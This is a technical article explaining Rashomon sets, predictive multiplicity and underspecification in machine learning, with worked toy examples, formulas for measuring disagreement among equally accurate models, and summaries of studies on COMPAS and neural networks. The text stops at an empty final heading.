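# Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity as evidence of underspecification

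## Why one dataset can be fitted equally well by different models

A machine-learning model is a rule that turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into a prediction. On many practical problems, many different rules fit the available examples about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A Rashomon set is all the models in a chosen class whose error lies within a set tolerance of the best one's. Models in the set can still give conflicting predictions for the same input, which is called predictive multiplicity. Whoever picks one model from the set therefore also decides, often without knowing it, what the system will predict in those disputed cases. A practical question is whether a system that contains several such models, with no way to tell which is right, can use their disagreement to hand the decision to someone else.

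### Training, testing and features

To train a model, a developer gathers labeled examples and chooses a class of candidate models, such as all decision trees of a certain size or all possible weight settings of a given neural network. A training procedure then searches the class for a model that makes few errors on the examples. Because a model can fit accidents of the sample, the developer also measures its error on a random part of the examples held out from training. These held-out examples are the ordinary test data. Because they are chosen at random, they come from the same distribution as the training data, meaning the same sources in the same proportions. A good result on them does not ensure a good result on shifted data, which come from a different distribution, for example from another hospital, another camera or a later year.

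A model's performance on shifted data depends on which features it uses. A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label. A causal feature still predicts the label when circumstances change, whereas a spurious feature predicts it in training but not where the model is used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes many cases of networks relying on spurious features. Cows mostly stand on grass in training photographs, so a network can do well by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

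### Two features and four perfect rules

In a toy example, a developer has 100 training pictures for a model that should recognise a kind of object. Two bits describe each picture, one for shape and one for background. In 50 pictures both bits and the label are 1, and in the other 50 all three are 0. Shape is the causal feature because it determines what kind of object is pictured. The background matches the label only because of where the photographer happened to stand.

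Two bits give four possible pictures, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. The training data fix the correct output for two of the pictures and leave the other two free, so 2² = 4 rules fit all 100 examples. These are "follow the shape", "follow the background", "1 only if both bits are 1" and "1 if either bit is 1". Each of the other twelve rules gets at least 50 examples wrong.

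| Rule | Shape 1, background 1 | Shape 0, background 0 | Shape 1, background 0 | Shape 0, background 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Background | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a picture with shape 1 and background 0, the "shape" and "either" rules give 1, while the "background" and "both" rules give 0. Such a picture is a conflict input, one whose causal and spurious features indicate different labels. In the opposite conflict, with shape 0 and background 1, "shape" and "both" give 0, while "background" and "either" give 1.

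All four rules would still be perfect after a million more pictures with matching bits. Each would also score 100 per cent on ordinary test data, because that data contains no conflict inputs either.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this problem in a real network trained to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. A standard three-layer network learned the location rule. It did very well on ordinary test images but dropped to random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between location and label. People would go by shape, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that a network cannot infer that preference from the training data. A convolutional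 network could not have learned the location rule, because it applies the same detectors all over the image. The developer's choice of model class can therefore exclude a rule that fits the training data.

### Breiman's Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses in court report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) attacked statisticians' habit of assuming a form for the process that produced their data, fitting it, checking the fit, and then drawing conclusions about nature from the fitted equation. Suppose, he wrote, that two statisticians do this with different kinds of model, and both models pass the usual checks. They would then have different accounts of the same mechanism and no way to choose between them.

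Breiman's main illustration is a regression in which the analyst wants the best five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and in general many of the resulting equations have errors within one per cent of the lowest. The three such equations he printed as examples use fourteen different variables between them, and the only variable that appears twice has a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in the other. An analyst who saw only one of these equations would draw confident conclusions about which variables matter.

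He found the same thing in other kinds of models. When he removed a random two or three per cent of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random initial weights. The runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

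Breiman took this as a reason to distrust explanations drawn from a single model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) points out that Breiman's opponents cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data. Breiman worried less about prediction, and he suggested aggregating many competing models, which tends to make predictions steadier and more accurate. Concern about prediction came later. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) distinguishes good models that give conflicting explanations from good models that give conflicting predictions. For example, one model may predict that a defendant will reoffend while an equally accurate one predicts the opposite. The paper's formal definition counts conflicts on the training examples. By that count the toy problem has none, because the four rules agree on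 all 100 pictures and conflict only on pictures that the developer has never seen.

### Underspecification and structural conflict

Nineteen years after Breiman's paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described the same problem in modern systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data, even if the model class and training data stay the same. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. This causes harm when those models behave differently in use, because nothing in the procedure favors the one that behaves well. D'Amour later wrote in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) that he noticed only after the project that Breiman's paper already contained a small version of the same experiment.

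Researchers already knew that models fail on shifted data, and D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the common explanation, structural conflict. In a structural conflict, the rule people want is not the best predictor on the training distribution, so training for accuracy favours a misleading feature. Their example comes from dermatology. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they judged cancerous, and a network for diagnosing lesions came to rely heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the image did not show. If so, the ink carries information beyond the lesion's appearance, and the most accurate model on the training distribution has to use it. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on ordinary test data, but in a clinic where the model helps make the diagnosis, nobody will have drawn ink beforehand.

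The toy problem has no such conflict, because the shape rule is perfect on the training data and using the background can't improve accuracy. A conflict would arise if a faulty camera recorded the wrong shape in five of the 100 pictures, including some with each label, but always recorded the background correctly. The background rule would then fit all 100 pictures, while the shape rule would fit 95.

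These two causes of failure should look different when the same system is trained several times. Under structural conflict, maximising accuracy leads every run towards the same misleading feature, so the trained models should have the same defect. Under underspecification, accuracy does not distinguish the candidate models, so the result depends on small accidents of training, such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The trained models should then have different defects. D'Amour and colleagues found this variation in image, language and medical models. They trace it to data that hold too little information to separate the features. In causal inference this is called a lack of positivity, meaning that some combinations of features never occur. The toy training set, for example, has 50 pictures of one kind, 50 of another, and none with shape 1 and background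 0.

If repeated runs score alike on ordinary test data but differ systematically on conflict inputs, the data did not determine which rule the model learned. Agreement between runs is less conclusive. D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining as only a "conservative indicator", since a few runs explore a small part of the Rashomon set. Runs can also agree because the training procedure favors one rule. A procedure that picks up backgrounds more easily than shapes might return the background rule on every run, even if three other rules fit equally well, and the developer would see a uniform defect that looks just like structural conflict.

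If underspecification is the cause, a developer can fix the problem by adding a requirement, such as that the model ignore the background. This should not reduce accuracy on ordinary test data, because at least one of the best models already meets the requirement. If the cause is structural conflict, the same requirement reduces accuracy. In the faulty camera example, the model misclassifies five more pictures.

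### Deferral, and three questions to keep apart

When nobody can say which requirement to add, a system can defer, or abstain, instead of choosing. It gives no answer on an input and passes it to a person or another process. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers itself. Marx and colleagues hint at deferral when they remark that, if good models conflict about a defendant, a court may want to ignore the prediction for that person or even not deploy the model.

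Suppose the developer of the toy system keeps all four perfect rules, and the system answers when they agree and defers when they disagree. If 20 of the next 100 pictures are conflict inputs, the system answers the other 80, all correctly, so its coverage is 80 per cent. A developer who instead picked one of the four rules at random would answer all 100 and expect to get 10 wrong. Picking the shape rule would give no wrong answers, so deferring also loses some answers that the right model would have supplied. *Exactness at Inference* (2026), a paper on systems that reason with explicit rules, describes a similar drawback. An engine that abstains whenever a premise is missing will also abstain where a guess from similar cases would have succeeded. The paper adds that on a benchmark that forces a choice, an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. Abstaining helps only in real use, and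 only where the surrounding organisation has some procedure for handling "unknown".

Whether deferral is sensible depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether several explanations of the data exist, whether their difference matters for the input at hand, and which explanation is right.

Whether several rules fit depends on the data and the model class, not on the picture being classified. In the toy problem several rules always fit, and that alone is no reason to defer. When a picture has shape 1 and background 1, all four rules give 1, and the developer can use the answer without knowing which rule is correct. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) make the general point in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers, that a set of good models matters only where choosing a different member would change a real-world outcome.

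A large set of good models does not imply much disagreement among them. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks on each of several datasets and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal models, and those models disagreed more about individual inputs. Varying the order of the data, or the units that dropout randomly switches off during training, tended to produce more near-optimal models whose predictions stayed fairly consistent. The work is a preprint and covers five modest benchmarks, but it is enough to show that counting good models is no substitute for checking whether they agree on a particular input.

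Disagreement between models about an input does not show which of them is right. D'Amour compares this to causal inference, where many causal accounts can be compatible with the same observations, and averaging the contradictory ones rarely gives the correct answer. For example, the average of the four toy rules on a picture with shape 1 and background 0 is exactly one half. D'Amour argues that developers have to go back to how they set up the problem, by stating more precisely what the model must do, bringing in knowledge of the subject, or collecting better data. A person who knows that the task is to recognise the object regardless of its background can label the disputed picture, but the 100 training pictures do not contain that knowledge.

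## The set of near-optimal models and how its size is measured

In the toy problem it is obvious which rules are good, but real data rarely separate models so clearly. Even the best model makes mistakes, and many others are worse by only a fraction of a per cent, so someone has to decide how much extra error a near-optimal model may have.

### The definition and its variants

The usual definition, in the form given by Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, starts from a class of models F and a loss, a number that measures a model's error on the training examples. Write L(f) for the average loss of model f, and f* for the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the Rashomon set is

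R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the loss is the share of examples a model gets wrong, then with ε = 0.05 the set contains every model that makes at most five more mistakes per hundred examples than the best one. If ε = 0 and the best model makes no mistakes, the set is the version space, which in the toy problem contains the four perfect rules.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) used a fixed reference model in place of f*. Semenova and colleagues explain that the reference is chosen in advance and does not depend on the sample, whereas f* is the model that performed best on it. A bank could use its current model as the reference and ask which alternatives perform about as well. A weaker reference makes the set larger. A third version, the anchored Rashomon set, has no comparison model and includes every model whose loss is below a fixed number.

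All of these use error on a sample. The "true" Rashomon set uses error on the whole distribution, which nobody can observe. Semenova and colleagues show that, for a model chosen before anyone looks at the data, if its training error is at most η, its true error is at most η + t with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. For t = 0.1, that probability is at least 86 per cent with 100 examples and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. The guarantee covers only new inputs from the same distribution, so it does not cover conflict inputs that the training data lacked.

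### Choosing the tolerance

Marx and colleagues advise choosing ε so that the set probably contains the model that will do best in deployment. The model with the lowest training error may be ahead by luck, because two equally good models will often differ by a few mistakes on 100 examples. Setting ε to zero would then exclude good models. In the faulty-camera version of the toy problem, any ε below 0.05 excludes the shape rule, the only rule that would still work elsewhere.

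Researchers mostly try a range of values. Semenova and colleagues used 0.05 and found that their main results kept the same shape at other settings. Apicella and colleagues used ten values between 0.001 and 0.03.

A tolerance is also hard to defend if it is large enough to admit a model that ignores its input. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, studied COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend within two years. Their reference model was wrong on 34.8 per cent of the training examples, and a constant rule, which gives everyone the same answer, was wrong on 44.8 per cent. The set contained 5,679 models at ε = 0.09 and 11,446 at ε = 0.10, because the larger tolerance admitted the constant rule and the many lists that do no better than it. The toy problem has the same kind of jump. Eight of its sixteen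 rules, including the two constant ones, are wrong on exactly half of the pictures, so the set has four rules for any ε below 0.5 and twelve from 0.5 upwards.

The size of the set is very sensitive to ε even well below that point. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as a list of yes-or-no predictions for N records, so there are 2^N possible models. This gives the largest Rashomon set that any class could produce. The paper shows that the set grows very quickly with ε and that, for large datasets and small ε, the average member has an error rate higher than the best model's by the full ε. A simple count makes both results plausible. Suppose one list of predictions is right on all of 100 records. About 79 million lists make at most five errors, and 95 per cent of those make exactly five, so someone who picks a member at random should expect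 to lose nearly all the accuracy that the tolerance allows. About 19 trillion lists make at most ten errors, so doubling the tolerance multiplies the size of the set by about 245,000.

The set can also change when the input distribution does, but *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* reports that a set computed once remains valid under small shifts. In the toy problem, the background rule is wrong on every conflict input and the shape rule on none, so at ε = 0.05 a shift is small enough to leave the set unchanged if conflict inputs still make up no more than five per cent of the pictures. The stable set then still includes the background rule, even though it is a bad rule.

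### Volume, ratio and the prior

The Rashomon volume is the size of the Rashomon set. When the model class is finite, it can be the number of models in the set. A continuous class, such as linear equations with real coefficients, has infinitely many models, so the analyst measures the volume of the region that the near-optimal models occupy. In both cases, the analyst may weight the models by a prior, a distribution that assigns higher probability to models considered more plausible, or more likely to come up, before seeing the data.

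Volumes of different classes are hard to compare, so Semenova and colleagues divide the volume of the Rashomon set by the volume of the whole class. The result, the Rashomon ratio, is the probability that a model drawn at random from the prior is near-optimal. In the toy problem, with equal weight on each rule, it is 4/16, or 25 per cent.

They introduced the ratio to find out whether a simple, accurate model is likely to exist. Suppose one per cent of the 100,000 models in a complex class are near-optimal, and that the simple models are a random sample of that class. Then a set of 526 simple models would have a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one near-optimal model. The paper acknowledges that simple models aren't a random sample of complex ones, but the calculation shows why a high ratio makes it more likely that an accurate model people can read exists.

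### Listing every good model

For some classes of simple models, an algorithm can list the entire Rashomon set. Mata and colleagues did this for rule lists, chains of if-then statements that end in a default answer. One such list predicts reoffending for men with juvenile crimes, then for people aged 18 to 20 without prior offences, and predicts no reoffending for everyone else. With 64 possible conditions and at most three rules, there are about 32,800 candidates, and each further rule allowed would multiply that number by 128.

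CorelsEnum builds rule lists one rule at a time, counting the mistakes made so far at every step. Later rules cannot undo those mistakes, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that applies. If the count is already above the threshold, the algorithm drops the partial list and all its possible completions. It also skips lists that differ only in the order of neighbouring rules with the same prediction. On COMPAS, it found 23,354 lists in 1,058 seconds. An earlier method, which found lists in order from best to worst, had found 40 after 6,021 seconds.

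TreeFARMS enumerates the whole Rashomon set of sparse decision trees, meaning trees with few branches. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* for the experiments on label noise described below. Linear classifiers cannot be listed one by one, so they listed the distinct sets of predictions that near-optimal classifiers make on the training data. Their program first sets aside every example that all near-optimal models classify correctly, since those models agree on it. It then searches through the possible combinations of predictions on the remaining examples and abandons any combination that no near-optimal model produces.

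### A formula for linear regression

Ridge regression has an exact formula for the volume. It fits a linear equation by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, C times the sum of the squared coefficients. Away from the best coefficients, this loss rises as a quadratic function, so the near-optimal coefficients fill an ellipsoid. Its half-width along the i-th axis is √(ε/(σᵢ² + C)), where σᵢ, a singular value of the input data, measures how far the training inputs extend in that direction. With p coefficients, the volume is

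V = π^(p/2) ε^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) × the product over i of 1/√(σᵢ² + C),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. Doubling ε multiplies this volume by 2^(p/2), or 1,024 for an equation with 20 coefficients.

For the toy data, let the prediction be w₁ × shape + w₂ × background. Then σ² is 100 in the direction where both weights rise together, and 0 in the direction where one rises as the other falls by the same amount. Without a penalty, the ellipse is infinitely long in the second direction, because any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. With C = 1 and ε = 1, the half-widths are about 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second. Both weights are 0.495 at the centre of the ellipse, which contains both the pure shape model (1, 0) and the pure background model (0, 1).

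The formula does not include the labels. Semenova and colleagues point out that this makes ridge regression unusual, since the volume generally depends on the labels for other methods. Shuffling the labels of the 100 pictures would move the ellipse but not change its size. This is a reasonable property for studying underspecification, because the ellipse's size reflects how poorly the training inputs separate the two features, which is the problem with the toy data.

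### Estimating the ratio by sampling

When the near-optimal models cannot be listed and no formula gives the size of the set, the analyst can draw models at random from the prior and calculate the share that fall within the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues call this rejection sampling. Estimating the true share to within t with confidence 1 − α takes at least ln(2/α)/(2t²) draws, or about 18,400 for an error of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence.

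Random sampling fails when good models are very rare. For decision trees of depth seven, Semenova and colleagues found that "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ or 10⁻³⁸ per cent and small ones 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less, so no feasible number of random draws would hit the set. They used importance sampling instead, which draws from a different distribution, concentrated near the good models, and corrects for the bias by weighting each draw. In the toy problem, one could draw each of the four perfect rules with a probability of 20 per cent and let the other twelve share the remaining 20. A draw then lands in the set 80 per cent of the time, and each hit is weighted by the rule's prior probability divided by its new one, (1/16)/0.2 = 0.3125. The estimate averages 0.8 × 0.3125 = 25 per cent, which is the true ratio. For the real trees, Semenova and colleagues drew 250,000 trees for each split of the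 data and gave each leaf the label that fitted the training examples there.

### Neural networks

For a neural network, the obvious prior is the distribution from which training draws the initial weights. The ratio is then the probability that a random, untrained network performs nearly as well as the best trained one. This probability is usually far too small to estimate by rejection sampling. Volume in weight space can also mislead, because many different weight settings can give the same function. In many networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out of it leaves every prediction unchanged. Semenova and colleagues warn that a change of parametrisation can inflate or shrink the volume artificially.

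Apicella and colleagues call the exact set for neural networks generally intractable, so they worked with pools of 100 trained networks. They calculate the share of networks in a pool whose test accuracy is within ε of the pool's best. To check how large a pool has to be, they drew smaller pools from the full one at random. With 10 networks, the estimated share typically differed from the full pool's figure by 14 percentage points, and with 50 by about three. The check shows that the estimate stabilizes, but only relative to the 100 networks, all of which came from one training procedure. The method measures how often training ends near the pool's best result, not the volume of the near-optimal set, because it leaves out good networks that training never reaches.

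### Rashomon curves, simple classes and noisy labels

Semenova and colleagues also examined how the ratio changes as the class of models grows. They used decision trees of depth one to seven for 38 classification datasets and polynomials of increasing degree for 14 regression datasets. They plotted the lowest error in each class on the horizontal axis and the logarithm of the Rashomon ratio on the vertical axis. As the class grows, the error at first falls while the ratio stays about the same or rises. Then the error stops falling and the ratio drops. The curve looks like the Greek letter Γ, and they report this trend in all 52 datasets. They recommend choosing the class at the corner, the "Rashomon elbow", where the error is near its lowest and the ratio is still high.

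The count of 52 out of 52 is less decisive than it sounds, because the paper includes partial curves. Easy datasets show only the vertical part, and hard ones only the horizontal part. The toy problem would give a vertical part. Six rules need at most one question about the picture: "shape", "background", their opposites and the two constant rules. Two of these six are perfect, so the ratio is 33 per cent. Among all 16 rules, the ratio falls to 25 per cent while the best error stays at zero.

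Semenova and colleagues (2023) explain why simpler model classes tend to have higher Rashomon ratios. When trees can grow one level deeper, each bad tree gives rise to many more bad ones, and the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. They prove that the ratio falls with depth if every leaf of a good tree correctly classifies a clear majority of its examples and there are enough useless features that no good tree can be built from them alone. In their calculations on 19 datasets, the ratio fell as trees became deeper and as linear models used more features.

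The same paper attributes the large ratios often found for data about people, such as medical or criminal records, to noisy labels. Noise makes a complex model's training error a worse guide to its error on new data. An analyst who checks for this will switch to a simpler class, which tends to have a higher ratio. Noise also enlarges the set when the class stays the same. The researchers randomly flipped up to 25 per cent of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 repetitions at each noise level, and counted the near-optimal trees of depth four with TreeFARMS. On average, the number rose with the noise. They say that the evidence is mostly experimental and might not carry over to losses under which a single badly misclassified outlier could determine the whole set.

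The toy problem shows one way this can happen. Suppose someone mislabels 23 pictures in each group of 50. The four rules that were perfect now make 46 errors. A rule that is wrong about one of the two groups still makes 50, because the 23 errors it loses in that group are offset by 23 new ones in the other. The gap has shrunk from 50 errors to four, so at ε = 0.05 the set grows from four rules to twelve and the ratio rises from 25 to 75 per cent.

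### The ratio as evidence of underspecification

A large Rashomon ratio may not mean that the data leave open which rule the model should follow. This can be tested on the toy problem, where the ambiguity is known exactly. The table gives the ratio at ε = 0.05 for several versions of the problem and shows whether the Rashomon set still contains both the shape rule and the background rule.

| Version of the toy problem | Near-optimal rules | Ratio | Are shape and background both in the set? |
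|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all 16 rules | 4 of 16 | 25% | Yes |
| Only rules that need at most one question | 2 of 6 | 33% | Yes |
| A third bit that copies the background in training | 64 of 256 | 25% | Yes |
| 23 wrong labels in each group | 12 of 16 | 75% | Yes |
| Six more pictures with shape 1, background 0, label 1 | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | No |
| Also six pictures with shape 0, background 1, label 0 | 1 of 16 | 6.25% | No |

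In the first four rows the ratio ranges from 25 to 75 per cent, although the uncertainty about shape and background is the same in all of them. The third bit makes the situation worse, because the developer now has 64 rival rules instead of four, but the ratio stays the same. The ratio becomes informative in the last two rows, where only the data improve and the class, prior and tolerance stay fixed. Even there the tolerance matters, because with five extra pictures instead of six, the background rule would be wrong on 5 of 105. That is under the five per cent tolerance, so the rule would stay in the set despite direct evidence against it.

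The ratio also depends on whether one counts trees or the rules they express. A tree with a single split can test either bit and label its two leaves in four ways, which makes eight trees. Two of them are perfect, so the ratio is 25 per cent. But the eight trees express only six different rules, because each constant rule appears twice, so the ratio counted by rules is 33 per cent. The choice of prior matters too. If the analyst puts 80 per cent of the weight on the four rules that use exactly one bit and spreads the rest evenly over the other twelve, the original ratio rises from 25 to 43 per cent on the same data.

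Semenova and colleagues proposed the pattern Rashomon ratio to address the first problem. It treats models as identical if they make the same predictions on the training data. This removes duplicates, but also the disagreement that matters here. The four perfect rules make identical predictions on all 100 pictures, so they count as one pattern. The ratio is also a weak measure for very flexible classes, because as the class grows without limit, the ratio approaches a value that depends only on ε and the number of examples.

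The 2019 paper warns that strongly correlated features artificially lower the ordinary ratio, and suggests this may be why some datasets had low ratios even though every algorithm did well on them. But strong correlation between a causal and a spurious feature is also what produces underspecification, so a low ratio does not rule it out. The number of near-optimal models can also be enormous when the ratio is low. With 15 yes-or-no features, there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ full trees of depth seven, so if all trees count equally, even a ratio of 10⁻³⁷ per cent leaves more than 10¹²⁰ near-optimal ones.

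The number of near-optimal models also does not determine how much they disagree. In Apicella and colleagues' pools, nearly all the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, were near-optimal even at low tolerances, yet the near-optimal networks all gave the same answer on typically more than 80 per cent of the test images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the near-optimal set grew more slowly with ε, but its members gave conflicting answers on up to about half of the images. The second row of the toy table shows the same effect on a smaller scale, since its set contains two rules that disagree on every conflict input.

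## Measuring disagreement on a single input

A system that refers cases to a person when models disagree needs a measure of disagreement for each input. Researchers have proposed several, along with measures that summarise disagreement over a whole dataset.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement against a baseline model h₀, the one a developer would normally deploy. S is the Rashomon set around it. Ambiguity is the share of the n training examples on which at least one model in S contradicts the baseline:

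A = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from S:

D = max over h in S of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Ambiguity is the share of examples on which at least one model in the Rashomon set disagrees with the baseline, while discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model does. Ambiguity is therefore always at least as large, because different models can disagree with the baseline on different examples.

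Equally accurate models can disagree on individual inputs, as a dataset of 100 points shows. Every point has two features with values 0 or 1, and its label is + if exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier cannot reproduce this pattern, because it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff. Four linear classifiers tie for the best accuracy, with 75 points right, and each misclassifies a different 25.

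| Features (25 points each) | Correct label | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | − | − | − | − | + |
| 0, 1 | + | + | + | − | + |
| 1, 0 | + | + | − | + | + |
| 1, 1 | − | + | − | − | − |

Four classifiers each misclassify a different group of 25 out of 100 points. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50 per cent. Whichever of the four is the baseline, at least one of the others disagrees with it on every point, so the ambiguity is 100 per cent. If the points were people, everyone's prediction would depend on which classifier the developer happened to choose.

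### How many of the models disagree

An input adds the same amount to ambiguity whether one model among thousands disagrees on it or half of them do. Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, consider 1,000 examples and a tolerance of 0.001, which allows one mistake. If the model class is flexible enough to contain, for each example, a model that is wrong only on that example, ambiguity can be 100 per cent. Yet if the set consists of one perfect model and 1,000 models that each get a different example wrong, only one model in 1,001 disagrees with the rest on any given example.

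To count the dissenters, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, propose the conflict ratio. It is the share of models in the minority on an input x:

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀),

where n₁ models predict 1 and n₀ predict 0. It runs from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5 for an even split. They also define δ-ambiguity, the share of examples whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold δ. At δ = 0 this is ordinary ambiguity. In the example with 1,001 models, it falls from 100 per cent at δ = 0 to nothing at δ = 0.01.

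Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give different predictions for x. If a share p of the models predicts 1, two independent draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). On every point in the table above, one of the four classifiers differs from the other three, so the pairwise disagreement is 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 37.5 per cent. The probability that the two models agree is called self-consistency, and some researchers use it to decide when to abstain.

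These proportions depend on how the models entered the pool. Suppose a developer trains a network 100 times on the toy pictures and gets the shape rule in ten runs and the background rule in 90. On a conflict input the conflict ratio is 0.1, but this low ratio is not evidence for the background rule, because the training pictures fit both rules equally well and the split reflects only the biases of the training procedure. Ambiguity avoids this problem because it ignores how many models disagree, but it therefore counts an input as ambiguous even when disagreement is very rare.

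### Ranges of scores and Rashomon Capacity

Many classifiers produce a score for each class, which developers read as a probability, and then choose the class with the highest one. This last step can exaggerate a disagreement, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite decisions. One alternative is the gap between the highest and lowest score that good models give to the same input:

V(x) = max over h in S of h(x) − min over h in S of h(x).

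Watson-Daniels and colleagues introduced this measure in 2023 as the viable prediction range, according to *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024). The range can be wide. Hsu and Calmon trained 1,000 networks on the COMPAS data with different random seeds and kept those with a loss below 0.685, where the lowest loss was 0.68. The networks they kept gave one 49-year-old with two prior offences scores from 0.27 to 0.89.

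For the toy problem, the ellipse of near-optimal ridge regressions (with C = 1 and ε = 1) gives the exact range of scores. A picture with shape 1 and background 1 gets a score between 0.85 and 1.13, a range of 0.28. A picture with shape 1 and background 0 gets a score between −0.22 and 1.21, a range of 1.42. The second range is wider than 1 because a linear equation can give values below 0 and above 1.

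Rashomon Capacity is a measure for any number of classes. For one input x, each good model supplies a list of probabilities over the c classes. The analyst puts a weight on each model and finds the central list q that lies closest to the models' lists on average. Distance here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The analyst then chooses the weights P that make this average distance as large as possible:

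C(x) = max over P of min over q of the average of KL(h(x) ‖ q) for h drawn from P,

and the Rashomon Capacity is 2 to the power C(x), with logarithms to base 2. It equals 1 if all the models give identical scores and c if, for every class, some good model is certain of that class. The name comes from information theory, where the same formula gives the capacity of a communication channel.

Hsu and Calmon compare three models that give class 1 probabilities of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 with two models that give 0.85 and 0.10. The capacity is about 1.01 for the three models and 1.37 for the two, so the two disagree much more. Small capacities can reflect large differences in scores. Scores of 0.5 and 0.1 give a capacity of only about 1.11, and they warn that anything above 1.1 may already be significant.

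The calculation needs at most c models, where c is the number of classes, even if the Rashomon set is infinite. At the optimum, every model with a positive weight is equally far from the centre q, and q is the weighted average of their scores. Each model's scores are c probabilities that add up to 1, so only c − 1 of them are free. By Carathéodory's theorem, q is therefore also a weighted average of the scores of at most c of these models. Keeping only those models leaves the centre and the average distance unchanged. With two classes, the two models needed are those with the highest and lowest scores, which also determine the viable prediction range.

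### What training accuracy limits

Accurate models cannot disagree much on the data that show them to be accurate. When two models give yes-or-no answers and disagree on an example, exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements is therefore at most the number of mistakes the two models make between them. If the baseline has error R and the other model at most R + ε, then

D ≤ 2R + ε.

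The four linear classifiers reach this limit, since 2 × 25 per cent is 50 per cent. Marx and colleagues conclude that a less accurate baseline leaves more room for multiplicity, and that anyone measuring it should start from the best baseline available.

The same counting applies to ordinary test data. If two networks each misclassify one per cent of the test examples, they disagree on at most two per cent. It also applies to shifted data, but nobody knows the error rates there in advance. The four toy rules make no errors on the training pictures, so the bound on their disagreement there is zero, but this does not limit how much they disagree on conflict inputs.

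| Measure, for the four perfect rules | Pictures whose bits match | Conflict inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 0% | 100% |
| Discrepancy (baseline: shape rule) | 0% | 100% |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0% | 50% |
| Conflict ratio | 0 | 0.5 |
| Range of scores | 0 | 1 |
| Rashomon Capacity | 1 | 2 |

Every measure reaches its maximum on conflict inputs. The measures don't depend on correct labels, so the developer can calculate them on unlabelled pictures from the place where the system will be used.

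The inequality also gives a lower bound on error. If two models disagree on a share d of any collection of inputs, their error rates on that collection add up to at least d, so at least one of them has an error rate of d/2 or more. The shape and background rules disagree on every conflict input, so at least one of them is wrong on at least half of them. Agreement doesn't prove that either model is right, because both may make the same mistake.

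### Exact calculation for linear models, and two studies of recidivism

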